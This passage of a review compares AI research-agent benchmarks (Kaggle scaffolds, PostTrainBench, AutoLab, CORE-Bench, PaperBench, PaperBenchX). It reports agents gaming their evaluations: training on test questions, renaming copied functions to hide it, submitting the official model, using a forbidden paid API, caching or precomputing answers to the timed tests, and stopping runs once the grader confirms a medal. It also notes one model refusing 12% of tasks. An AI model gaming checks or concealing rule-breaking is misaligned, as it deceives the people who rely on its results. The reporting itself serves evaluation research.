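| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 points |

Switching from AIDE to MARS adds 20.0 points with the older model and 23.6 with the newer one. MARS with the older model scores higher than either of the other two scaffolds with the newer model.

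In these results, the rise from 16.9% to 62.7% breaks down roughly into three steps. Replacing o1-preview with Gemini 3 Pro inside AIDE, on a better GPU, adds 15.5 points. Replacing AIDE with MARS adds 23.6, and the second search tree and extra hardware of MARS+ add 6.7. Switching scaffolds therefore accounts for about half of the rise in this breakdown, though changing the order of the steps would change the shares.

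Part of that gain comes from producing valid submissions more often. On high-complexity competitions with Gemini 3 Pro, MARS produced one in every run, while AIDE did so in only 56%. MARS also looks up candidate model designs on the web before it starts, so some of its advantage may come from extra information. It also costs more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged $60.50 per competition, compared with $39.00 for AIRA-dojo and $10.60 for AIDE. But when Chen and colleagues limited MARS to four hours, it cost $9.60 and won medals in 28.4% of runs, more than AIRA-dojo or AIDE did in 24 hours. Chen and colleagues built MARS, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

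### Harder competitions

Scores fall with complexity, but where they fall most has changed. In 2024, o1-preview won medals about four times as often on low-complexity competitions as on medium ones, and did no worse on high-complexity ones than on medium. MLEvolve wins medals only about 1.25 times as often on low-complexity competitions as on medium ones. Its larger drop is from medium to high complexity, where it wins medals in seven of the 15 competitions (46.7%).

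The way agents fail has also changed since 2024, when they often submitted nothing valid, in many cases without having used the tool for checking submissions. Some ended their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely considered how long their code would take. The newer agents MARS+ and MLEvolve made a valid submission every time, so they failed only when their predictions were not good enough.

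The complexity levels measure how long a competition would take an engineer rather than how much the agent has to decide. Even the hardest competition comes with a clear problem statement, well-documented data and a fixed metric. The drop from 80% to 47% is therefore evidence that agents do worse on longer engineering jobs even when the goal is set for them.

### Objections to the medal count

All 75 competitions are public, and winners often post their methods, so a model may have learned the solutions in training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could continue several rows of a Kaggle dataset on the Titanic's passengers. To test whether familiarity with the competitions raised GPT-4o's scores, they measured how much probability its base model gave to the text of each competition's page and most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between this probability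 and the scores. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise their origin, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

This is fair evidence that GPT-4o's score did not come from memorised solutions, although the rewritten description of the molecule contest still contains its distinctive column names. The results also don't rule out memorisation in later models, which were trained on other data. For MARS, Chen and colleagues found no medal-winning code more than 60% similar to a top public notebook, but this check would miss borrowed ideas. Some newer scaffolds borrow ideas openly. ML-Master 2.0, which reached 56.4%, first builds up its knowledge on 407 other Kaggle competitions, and MLEvolve starts with a list of recommended models drawn partly from competition platforms.

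Another objection is that an agent that tries many scripts and submits the one with the highest validation score will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Suppose 100 scripts all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the agent tests each on 1,000 held-back examples. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the agent would expect 92.4% and get 90% on the test set. The gap is smaller in practice because scripts tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same errors.

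When Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o for 100 hours and graded its chosen script every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had switched to a worse script. Noise in the validation scores lowers the medal rate because the grader uses separate test data. Human contestants face the same problem, but they can have up to five submissions scored each day. Newer scaffolds try to make validation more reliable. MARS checks that its training and validation data don't overlap, and MLEvolve has an agent that looks for leakage between them.

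Scores become inflated if test results influence the choice of submission. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview's medal rate rises from 16.9% to 34.1%, but this counts a competition as won if any attempt earns a medal. If *c* of *n* runs earn medals, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one medal is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. An agent that earns a medal in four of 16 runs would score 96% with *k* = 8, although it has no way to identify the attempt to submit. Leeroo, an agent with a medal rate of 50.7%, stops a run early once the benchmark's grader confirms a medal.

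The same concern may apply to *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026), which reports a medal rate of 85.7%. Its agent won medals in six of seven selected low-complexity competitions, with one run each, while the next-best agents won five. The system returns official scores to the agent as it works. If those scores came from the test answers, the agent was using the test set to choose its submission.

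Finally, agents win medals against the scores of people who used older tools. In a 2019 contest on diabetic eye disease, MLEvolve used DINOv3, an image model released in 2025. The 2024 agents won their medals mostly on competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, though those are often harder as well. MARS+ won gold in 33.8% of runs, silver in 16.4% and bronze in 12.4%, even though gold covers the fewest places in most contests. This suggests that some old leaderboards are now easy to beat, though the rebuilt test sets may also contribute to the high share of golds.

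In reply, Chan and colleagues say that they based the complexity levels on what an engineer would find difficult today, and that sample and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards. Human contestants also often had weeks or months, while the agents had a day or less. The objection weakens claims that agents match human medallists, but it matters less for comparisons between agents, because they are all scored against the same leaderboards.

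## Long optimisation tasks set against human experts

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents with human experts who had the same amount of time to work on the same seven problems, called RE-Bench. Kaggle medals don't provide this comparison because the human contestants often had more time than the agents but older tools.

Researchers later used the human results in forecasts. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with HCAST, a set of software tasks also calibrated on human performance. If the 2025 trend in the combined results continued, AI systems would be able to do software tasks that take a person a month within five years.

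PostTrainBench and AutoLab, two tests from 2026, compare the agent with work that experts finished earlier, either the official version of a language model or a reference solution. A high score means the agent came close to the experts' result, but the experts did not have to produce it within the agent's time limit.

### From base model to assistant in ten hours

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Rank and colleagues give an agent a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or hyperparameters. They pair each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the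 test questions, alter the evaluation script or submit a different model. It may run the script while it works, so it can choose among its versions of the model by their test scores.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 problems. The agent looked for public coding data, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. At that speed, training would have taken nearly 15 hours, but it timed out after almost six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

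To combine the benchmarks, Rank and colleagues weight each one by

1 / (official model's score − base model's score),

and scale the weights to add up to one. The gap is 83.5 points on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software function correctly, and 27.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Their weights are 0.0746 and 0.2265, so closing either gap completely adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score. An overall score can therefore also be read as the average share of the gap that the agent closed. The table gives both figures. The scores up to Opus 4.6 come from Rank and colleagues, and those of the later agents from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a multi-agent scaffold built for this kind of work.

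| Model | Scaffold | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | – | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1% | 22% |
| Base models, untrained, with examples in the prompt | – | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6% | 48% |
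| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% |
| Official models | – | 51.1% | 100% |

The early part of this rise is less impressive than it looks, because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they score 8.5%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. An agent could close about 60% of the gap just by teaching the model to name one of the options, and Opus 4.6's models averaged 25.5%. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% overall fairly easily, but thought that getting close to 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods.

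The latest agents score above 30%, but the models they train still fall far below the official models on the harder benchmarks. Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.5% on AIME, compared with 29.2% for the official models, and 26.4% on creative writing, compared with 70.2%.

On narrow targets, agents sometimes beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scores 67%. Google had many more GPU hours, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on a single test. The same agent trained on BFCL's test data in several other runs. A check cleared the 89% run, but the score is reliable only if that check would have caught such training.

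### One method, many versions

Rank and colleagues read the training scripts and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its script per task, sometimes more. Agents' rewrites mostly changed the data, the formatting and the hyperparameters.

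TrainExplorer is designed to counter this habit. Before training starts, a planning agent lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Each later experiment changes only one component, so that the agents can tell what caused a gain. With GLM-5.2 as the model, TrainExplorer switched strategy at a rate of 37.5% and scored 39.0%, compared with 9.5% and 31.7% for Claude Code. On the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage and to 34.2% without the one-change rule. The developers tested their own system, and its library gave it information that the plain agents would have had to find for themselves. Even so, the result suggests that agents can carry out more strategies than they choose to try.

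Extra time had limited benefits. Agents reached 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept gaining up to the ten-hour limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

Building the training pipeline also takes up part of the ten hours. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes that work by offering training, evaluation and access to stronger models as ready-made services, with a $500 budget per benchmark. The agent may also rewrite the scaffold in which the small model runs. Opus 5 did best of six models, closing on average 48% of the remaining gap on five benchmarks. It raised the target system from 31.7% to 97.8% on AIME and from 17.7% to 50.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a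 test of fixing software bugs. These scores aren't comparable with PostTrainBench's because the starting model, permitted changes and benchmarks differ. They also don't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the new scaffold.

### Cheating under pressure

A second language-model agent inspects each PostTrainBench submission, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. In the later rounds of testing, it flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model.

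One violation seems to have happened because the agent forgot a rule. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. About four and a half hours later, when the model it was training was still producing garbled text, it used the interface to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had by then dropped out of the text the agent could see.

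They also see a link between capability and rule-breaking, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). The evidence for a general link is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules and scored around 10%. The claim that better agents hide their cheating better is stronger, and the renamed functions are an early example.

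### AutoLab's scale

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 36 tasks that researchers and engineers took from problems they had met themselves. Fifteen involve speeding up ordinary software, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve developing models and four involve GPU kernels written in CUDA. Each task has a working but deliberately poor baseline, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and an expert's reference solution that the agent never sees.

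For tasks where improvements can span orders of magnitude, the score is

½ · ln(*m_B* / *m*) / ln(*m_B* / *m_R*),

where *m_B*, *m_R* and *m* are the running times of the baseline, the reference and the agent's program. Suppose the baseline takes 80 seconds and the expert's program 8. An agent that gets down to 20 seconds scores ½ · ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.30. Matching the expert gives 0.5, and full marks require 0.8 seconds. Other tasks use a straight line from baseline to reference. If the baseline has 40% accuracy and the reference 60%, an agent with 55% scores 0.75, and anything from 60% upwards scores 1. An average of 0.7 across all the tasks therefore doesn't mean 70% of expert performance.

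Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.50 and GPT-5.4 0.36. An agent's final score depended less on the quality of its first attempt than on whether it kept measuring and editing. Many runs ended badly for reasons that had little to do with coding skill. Some agents gave up after a brief look around, and others used up the whole budget without leaving a valid solution.

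### Average runs and best runs

Li and colleagues then used the same 36 tasks to study seven newer or comparable models more closely, running each model three times per task, for 756 runs in all. They did the runs between June and 10 July 2026, at a cost of about $100,000. Ten of the 13 authors work at Meituan, the Chinese company behind LongCat-2.0, one of the seven models. Favouritism is not a serious worry in the main scores, because automatic verifiers set them and LongCat came sixth.

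| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three | Model development | Software speed | Puzzles | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.675 | 0.852 | 0.617 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.879 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.645 | 0.590 | 0.816 | 0.490 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.793 | 0.386 |
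| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 0.785 | 0.301 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.529 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.214 |

The four columns on the right are averages of three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.652 here and 0.50 in the earlier test on the same tasks. Li and colleagues used Claude Code as the scaffold for all seven models, while Xu and colleagues used a simpler one, Terminus 2. Li and colleagues also told the agent to use the whole time budget and not to stop at the first improvement. Either change could explain the higher score. The instruction did not work very well, though, since Gemini and GPT-5.5 averaged little more than an hour per task.

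The gap between the top model, Opus 4.7, and the bottom model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 on the best of three runs. Counting only the best run helps erratic models more because it leaves out the runs that went wrong. DeepSeek gains 0.166 from the switch, while Opus gains 0.051. On a subset of 19 tasks, 13 of DeepSeek's 57 runs scored zero. The cap on scores probably also narrows the gap on the puzzles, where every model's best runs average at least 0.85.

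So the weaker models can often find a good solution but don't find it reliably. A run cost $89.90 on average with Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost about $50, less than one Opus run, and the best of the three scored 0.772 on average, higher than a typical Opus run. But someone has to identify the best run, and the published figure relies on the final verifier to do that, as with repeated attempts at Kaggle competitions.

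### Where runs go wrong

Li and colleagues had each agent save its work after every change. They scored these checkpoints and calculated three measures from them, without asking a language model for its opinion:

- **Solution framing** measures how soon the agent finds a strong direction. It takes the best score so far at each of 20 checkpoints, averages it separately over checkpoints 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20, and then averages the three results. An agent that reaches 0.6 at once gets 0.6. One that stays at 0.2 for ten checkpoints before reaching 0.6 gets 0.33.
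- **Execution** is the share of checkpoints that run and give correct output, with a deduction for failed builds along the way. A valid checkpoint counts 0.85 after one failed build and 0.5 after four or more.
- **Feedback control** combines how much of its peak score the agent keeps at the end with how fully and quickly it recovers from setbacks. Suppose a score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and takes two further checkpoints to return to 0.8, where the run ends. The agent gets 1 for keeping its peak and 0.5 for the recovery, or 0.75 overall.

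Execution scores varied least, from 0.880 to 0.967, so most agents can turn an idea into working code. Solution framing ranged from 0.473 to 0.612 and feedback control from 0.772 to 0.928. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same framing score and similar final results, but GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

Gemini's lead in feedback control is doubtful, though. It averaged only 2.5 scored rounds per run, compared with ten for GPT-5.5, so it had few setbacks to recover from. When it did have a setback, it earned 32% of the possible recovery credit, compared with GPT-5.5's 61%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LongCat's top score of 0.928 has a similar explanation.

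The CUDA tasks had the lowest framing score, 0.370, and the lowest execution score, 0.850, but agents mostly kept the gains they made (0.924). In one of these tasks, DeepSeek tried the stronger algorithm once, found it slow and dropped it for the rest of the run. A copy of the agent, started from the same code but with no memory of that attempt, tried the algorithm again, got it working and overtook the original. A poor choice of direction and a good choice badly carried out both keep the checkpoint scores low, so the framing score can't distinguish between them. DeepSeek's trouble in this task was partly that it carried out a good choice badly.

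Model development showed the opposite pattern, with the highest execution score (0.985) and the lowest feedback control score (0.743). Nearly every change ran, but agents had trouble keeping improvements. Noise is a likely cause, since a model's accuracy on a few dozen questions is harder to measure precisely than a kernel's running time.

In one such task, DeepSeek had to choose up to 5,000 training examples that would make a small model better at following instructions, with the training settings fixed. The untrained model scored 0.48 on a quick test of 50 questions, and one early selection scored 0.52. The standard error of such a test is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or 0.07, so the difference was within the noise. DeepSeek spent six more rounds trying to match or beat 0.52. It then tested on all 541 questions, which cut the standard error to 0.02, and every substantial round of training turned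 out to have made the model worse. Its best answer was to train on eight examples, a single update, which left the model about where it started. The verifier scored this answer 0.932.

### Memory and scaffolds

To measure how much an agent's experience within a task helps, Li and colleagues stopped runs near the midpoint and copied each one, keeping the code but removing the notes, comments and conversation history. They then compared the next saved solution from the original and the copy. Across 32 tasks, experience raised the scores of six of the seven models, by 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and up to 0.145 for LongCat. Kimi's average was 0.013 lower with experience because a few unfinished solutions scored zero, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

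Lessons from one task helped less reliably on another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on a source task and received it before attempting new tasks of the same type. DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and GLM-5.2's by 0.040, while Opus 4.7's barely changed and Gemini's and LongCat's fell by about 0.02. DeepSeek's lessons were largely about checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and its zero scores disappeared. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick from its source task to inputs that hardly ever repeated. Gemini took away a worse lesson, which it called "semantic mocking". On a task about speeding up the SHA-256 hash function, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test.

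Lessons also transferred badly between models. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's. A written summary helped more than access to the complete files of an earlier run. On average, three models gained 0.035 with the summary and lost 0.007 with the files.

Changing the scaffold mattered less than it did in Kaggle competitions. Li and colleagues ran three of the models in Claude Code, in their developers' own scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in all three, and no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035. Average scores varied slightly more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 in its own scaffold. The scaffold mattered much more in PostTrainBench, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. The AutoLab comparison uses newer models and scaffolds, and its agents start from working code, so a poor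 scaffold may be less likely to leave a run with no result.

A scaffold built for this work can still help. Li and colleagues let Opus 4.8 revise LongCat's scaffold over four rounds, using three of the software-speed tasks. The revised scaffold included reminders to find out what the verifier measures, try a larger change when progress stalls and restore the best version before finishing. It raised scores by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other software-speed tasks, but gave no clear gain on other types of task.

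### Three new solutions in 252

A high score doesn't show whether the agent had a new idea. Li and colleagues therefore took the best of three solutions for every model and task, 252 in total, and had Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. They gave it the code changes, the agent's journal and a description of the standard technique for the task. A solution counted as novel only if a competent practitioner would not recognise its core idea as known. Faster or more elegant versions of a known technique did not qualify, nor did combinations of known techniques. Li and colleagues then reviewed every candidate by hand and kept three.

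GLM-5.2 found an unusual way to build a comparison circuit without spare bits. Kimi predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the pixels move and correcting the remainder, and LongCat found a small set of bits in an image classifier that it could use to disable the whole network. All three combined familiar parts to suit the problem. The largest category by far, with 111 solutions, was stacking several standard optimisations. In one text-search task, an agent built the standard index and then added about ten small refinements over more than 20 rounds.

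The count of three is probably too low. Under the rubric, Opus 4.8 had to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and the manual review could remove candidates but not add any that the model had missed. The count is also the one result that Meituan's interest might have affected, because its researchers judged one of their own company's solutions to be novel, though excluding that solution would hardly change the overall finding. These tasks also reward only a better score, so an agent has no reason to look for a new method if known ones work well enough, unlike in benchmarks that test method invention directly.

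Solutions that exploited the test were more common, at 16. In a task on comparing a million pairs of strings, Claude worked out how the test program generated its random pairs, calculated all the answers before timing began and looked them up during the timed run. The verifier gave it full marks, although Xu and colleagues had used an agent to search for such loopholes when they built the benchmark. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16, which make up more than a fifth of its 36 best solutions, so shortcuts may partly explain its best-of-three score of 0.772.

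## Reproducing published papers, with and without their code

To reproduce a paper, an agent has to get a published result using the authors' method. This is much harder when the agent has only the paper than when it has the authors' code.

People often fail to reproduce papers, with or without the original code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. They could fully reproduce 18 of the 28 papers that had code and data. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that one long-running effort reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code. Some of an agent's failures will therefore be due to problems with the paper, unless the benchmark's designers exclude papers that nobody can reproduce.

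### Running the authors' code

Siegel and colleagues did leave them out. They chose 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science with code on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code in packages that others can run, and confirmed that each package worked. They then wrote questions about the output, such as a network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. An agent gets credit for a paper only if it answers every question about it correctly. Each paper comes in three levels of difficulty, with the same questions:

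- **Easy:** The agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers.
- **Medium:** The agent receives a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building the right software environment, and instructions for using it.
- **Hard:** The agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software and work out which command to run.

In September 2024, the best agent solved 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones. It used CORE-Agent, a scaffold adapted to this benchmark, and the only models tested were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The agent failed 40% of the easy tasks even though it was given the code's output, and its success rate was 39 percentage points lower on the hard tasks, where it had to run the code itself.

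### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

Scores on CORE-Bench's hard level rose slowly while testers used the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from a Princeton project that compares many models under the same conditions, reports 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both with CORE-Agent. Then Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead. The leaderboard team checked his results and published them in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

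| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With the old scaffold, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1. The team could not say why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

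Correcting the grading then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The automatic grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions had more than one valid reading. The team accepted eight answers after checking them by hand, and dropped one paper because its dataset was no longer online. These faults were much harder to notice when the best agents solved only a fifth of the tasks.

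Other faults had made the benchmark too easy. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of strong agents and found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a results file already in the package. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The claim that agents have solved this kind of task still holds after these corrections, because scores stayed close to the maximum. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, and several GPT models each missed only one in Codex. Agents in Codex also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 further tasks, most of them from physics and engineering.

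The revised tasks cast some doubt on the size of the scaffold effect, though. On these, Opus 4.5 scored 90% with Claude Code and 82% with CORE-Agent, a gap of 8 percentage points, or three tasks. The gap on the original set was 36 points. Faults in the old tasks may have hurt one scaffold more than the other. For GPT-5.4, the scaffold still mattered a lot, with scores of 95% in Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent. The model read its answer from an image of a graph in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs. Agents that gave up on the original code and used an image instead were right only about half the time.

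CORE-Bench also covers an easy selection of papers, because their code had to run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command and give stable results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises its bias towards projects that were already reproducible. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small, more realistic experiment with 20 papers that they had not selected for reproducibility. Five of the researchers each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex for half of the papers and no AI for the rest. Working without the agent took 2.1 times as long, and in 19 of the 25 assisted runs the agent did all the work after the initial set-up. However, they had no verified answers to check the results against, so the experiment is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

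### Rebuilding a paper from its text

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the authors' code. After the agent finishes, the graders copy its repository to a clean machine and run its script from the start, so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file.

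The grading rubric for each paper is a tree. The whole paper is at the top, and it branches into its main contributions and then into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest requirements, the leaves, are graded pass or fail and come in three types. A code leaf passes if the source code correctly implements something, an execution leaf passes if the script ran a certain experiment, and a result leaf passes if the outcome agrees with the paper. Each requirement is weighted by its importance relative to its neighbours, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

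For example, the tree for a hypothetical paper that proposes a new loss function might have one branch for accuracy, with a weight of 3, and another for tolerance of wrongly labelled data, with a weight of 1.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (weight 3) | Code for the new loss is correct | code | 2 | pass |
| Accuracy | Script trains networks with the old and new loss | execution | 1 | pass |
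| Accuracy | New loss gives higher accuracy | result | 1 | fail |
| Wrong labels (weight 1) | Code for corrupting labels is correct | code | 1 | pass |
| Wrong labels | Script trains networks on corrupted labels | execution | 1 | fail |
| Wrong labels | New loss loses less accuracy than the old one | result | 2 | fail |

The accuracy branch scores (2 + 1)/4, or 0.75, and the branch on wrong labels scores 1/4, or 0.25. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or 62.5%, although it reproduced neither of the paper's findings. The agent would still have scored 44% if it had written the same code but never run it. The same code would have scored 100% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code leaves.

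The table shows the scores at launch. The first four models' scores are averages over all 20 papers with a 12-hour limit. For the next two rows, Starace and colleagues removed o1's option to end the task early and changed its instructions so that it worked in small steps.

| Agent or group | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
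| o1 | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, no early stop, 12 hours | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, no early stop, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Human experts, three papers, 48 hours | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents earned nearly all their points for code that looked right. They rarely got the experiments to run properly, let alone match the paper.

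The human experts had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led in the early hours but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and took the lead after 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because three people attempted each paper and only the best attempt counts, whereas the agent's score is an average. The humans could also use AI assistants. Even so, they earned only 8.9% of the credit for results in 48 hours of work, so a low results score distinguishes agents from experts less clearly than the scores for code and execution do.

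All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show what agents can do now. Later PaperBench scores can also mislead, because some researchers run only the code-only version, Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses a small subset of Code-Dev and stops its agents after an hour. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev but only 24.4% on the full test, so a newer agent that scored 45% on Code-Dev would be barely ahead of o1. Scores on the two versions also correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.48).

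### One set of agents, three kinds of paper

Salunkhe and colleagues tested the same agents on papers with and without code. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and picked one result from each, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a satellite image dataset. An agent succeeds if it runs its own experiment and gets that number within a stated tolerance.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall. It reproduced 14 of the 34 papers that came with code, data and trained models (41%), 9 of the 33 where it had to retrain the model (27%), and 4 of the 33 where it had to write the code (12%). Muse Spark 1.2 did better on the papers without code, reproducing 15%, but all four agents did worst on that group.

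These figures may overstate how much the missing code matters, because each group contains different papers and each agent tried each paper once. Authors who don't release code may also describe their methods less fully. The 41% is more surprising, given that agents had solved nearly all of CORE-Bench by then. The agents may have been weaker, since the study included none of the GPT or Claude models that had done so well on CORE-Bench. The papers were probably harder too, because Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the files were available, whereas every CORE-Bench package had already run successfully.

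### PaperBenchX: antennas, molecules and robots

Stronger models have attempted a similar task outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 93 papers about electromagnetics, photonics (the control of light on chips and surfaces), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent receives the paper, a specification of what to reproduce, and software used in the field, such as an antenna simulator. It has between 4 and 72 hours, with a median of 7. The graders then rerun its whole workflow and score only what that run produces.

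The rubrics divide the work into modelling (setting up the right system), execution (running the simulation properly) and validation (showing that the output supports the paper's claim). A paper counts as fully reproduced if the agent scores above 90%. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Average score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
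| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, which Opus 5 then took over, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's work. For 71 of the 93 papers, no model achieved a full reproduction. Average scores by field ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in materials science.

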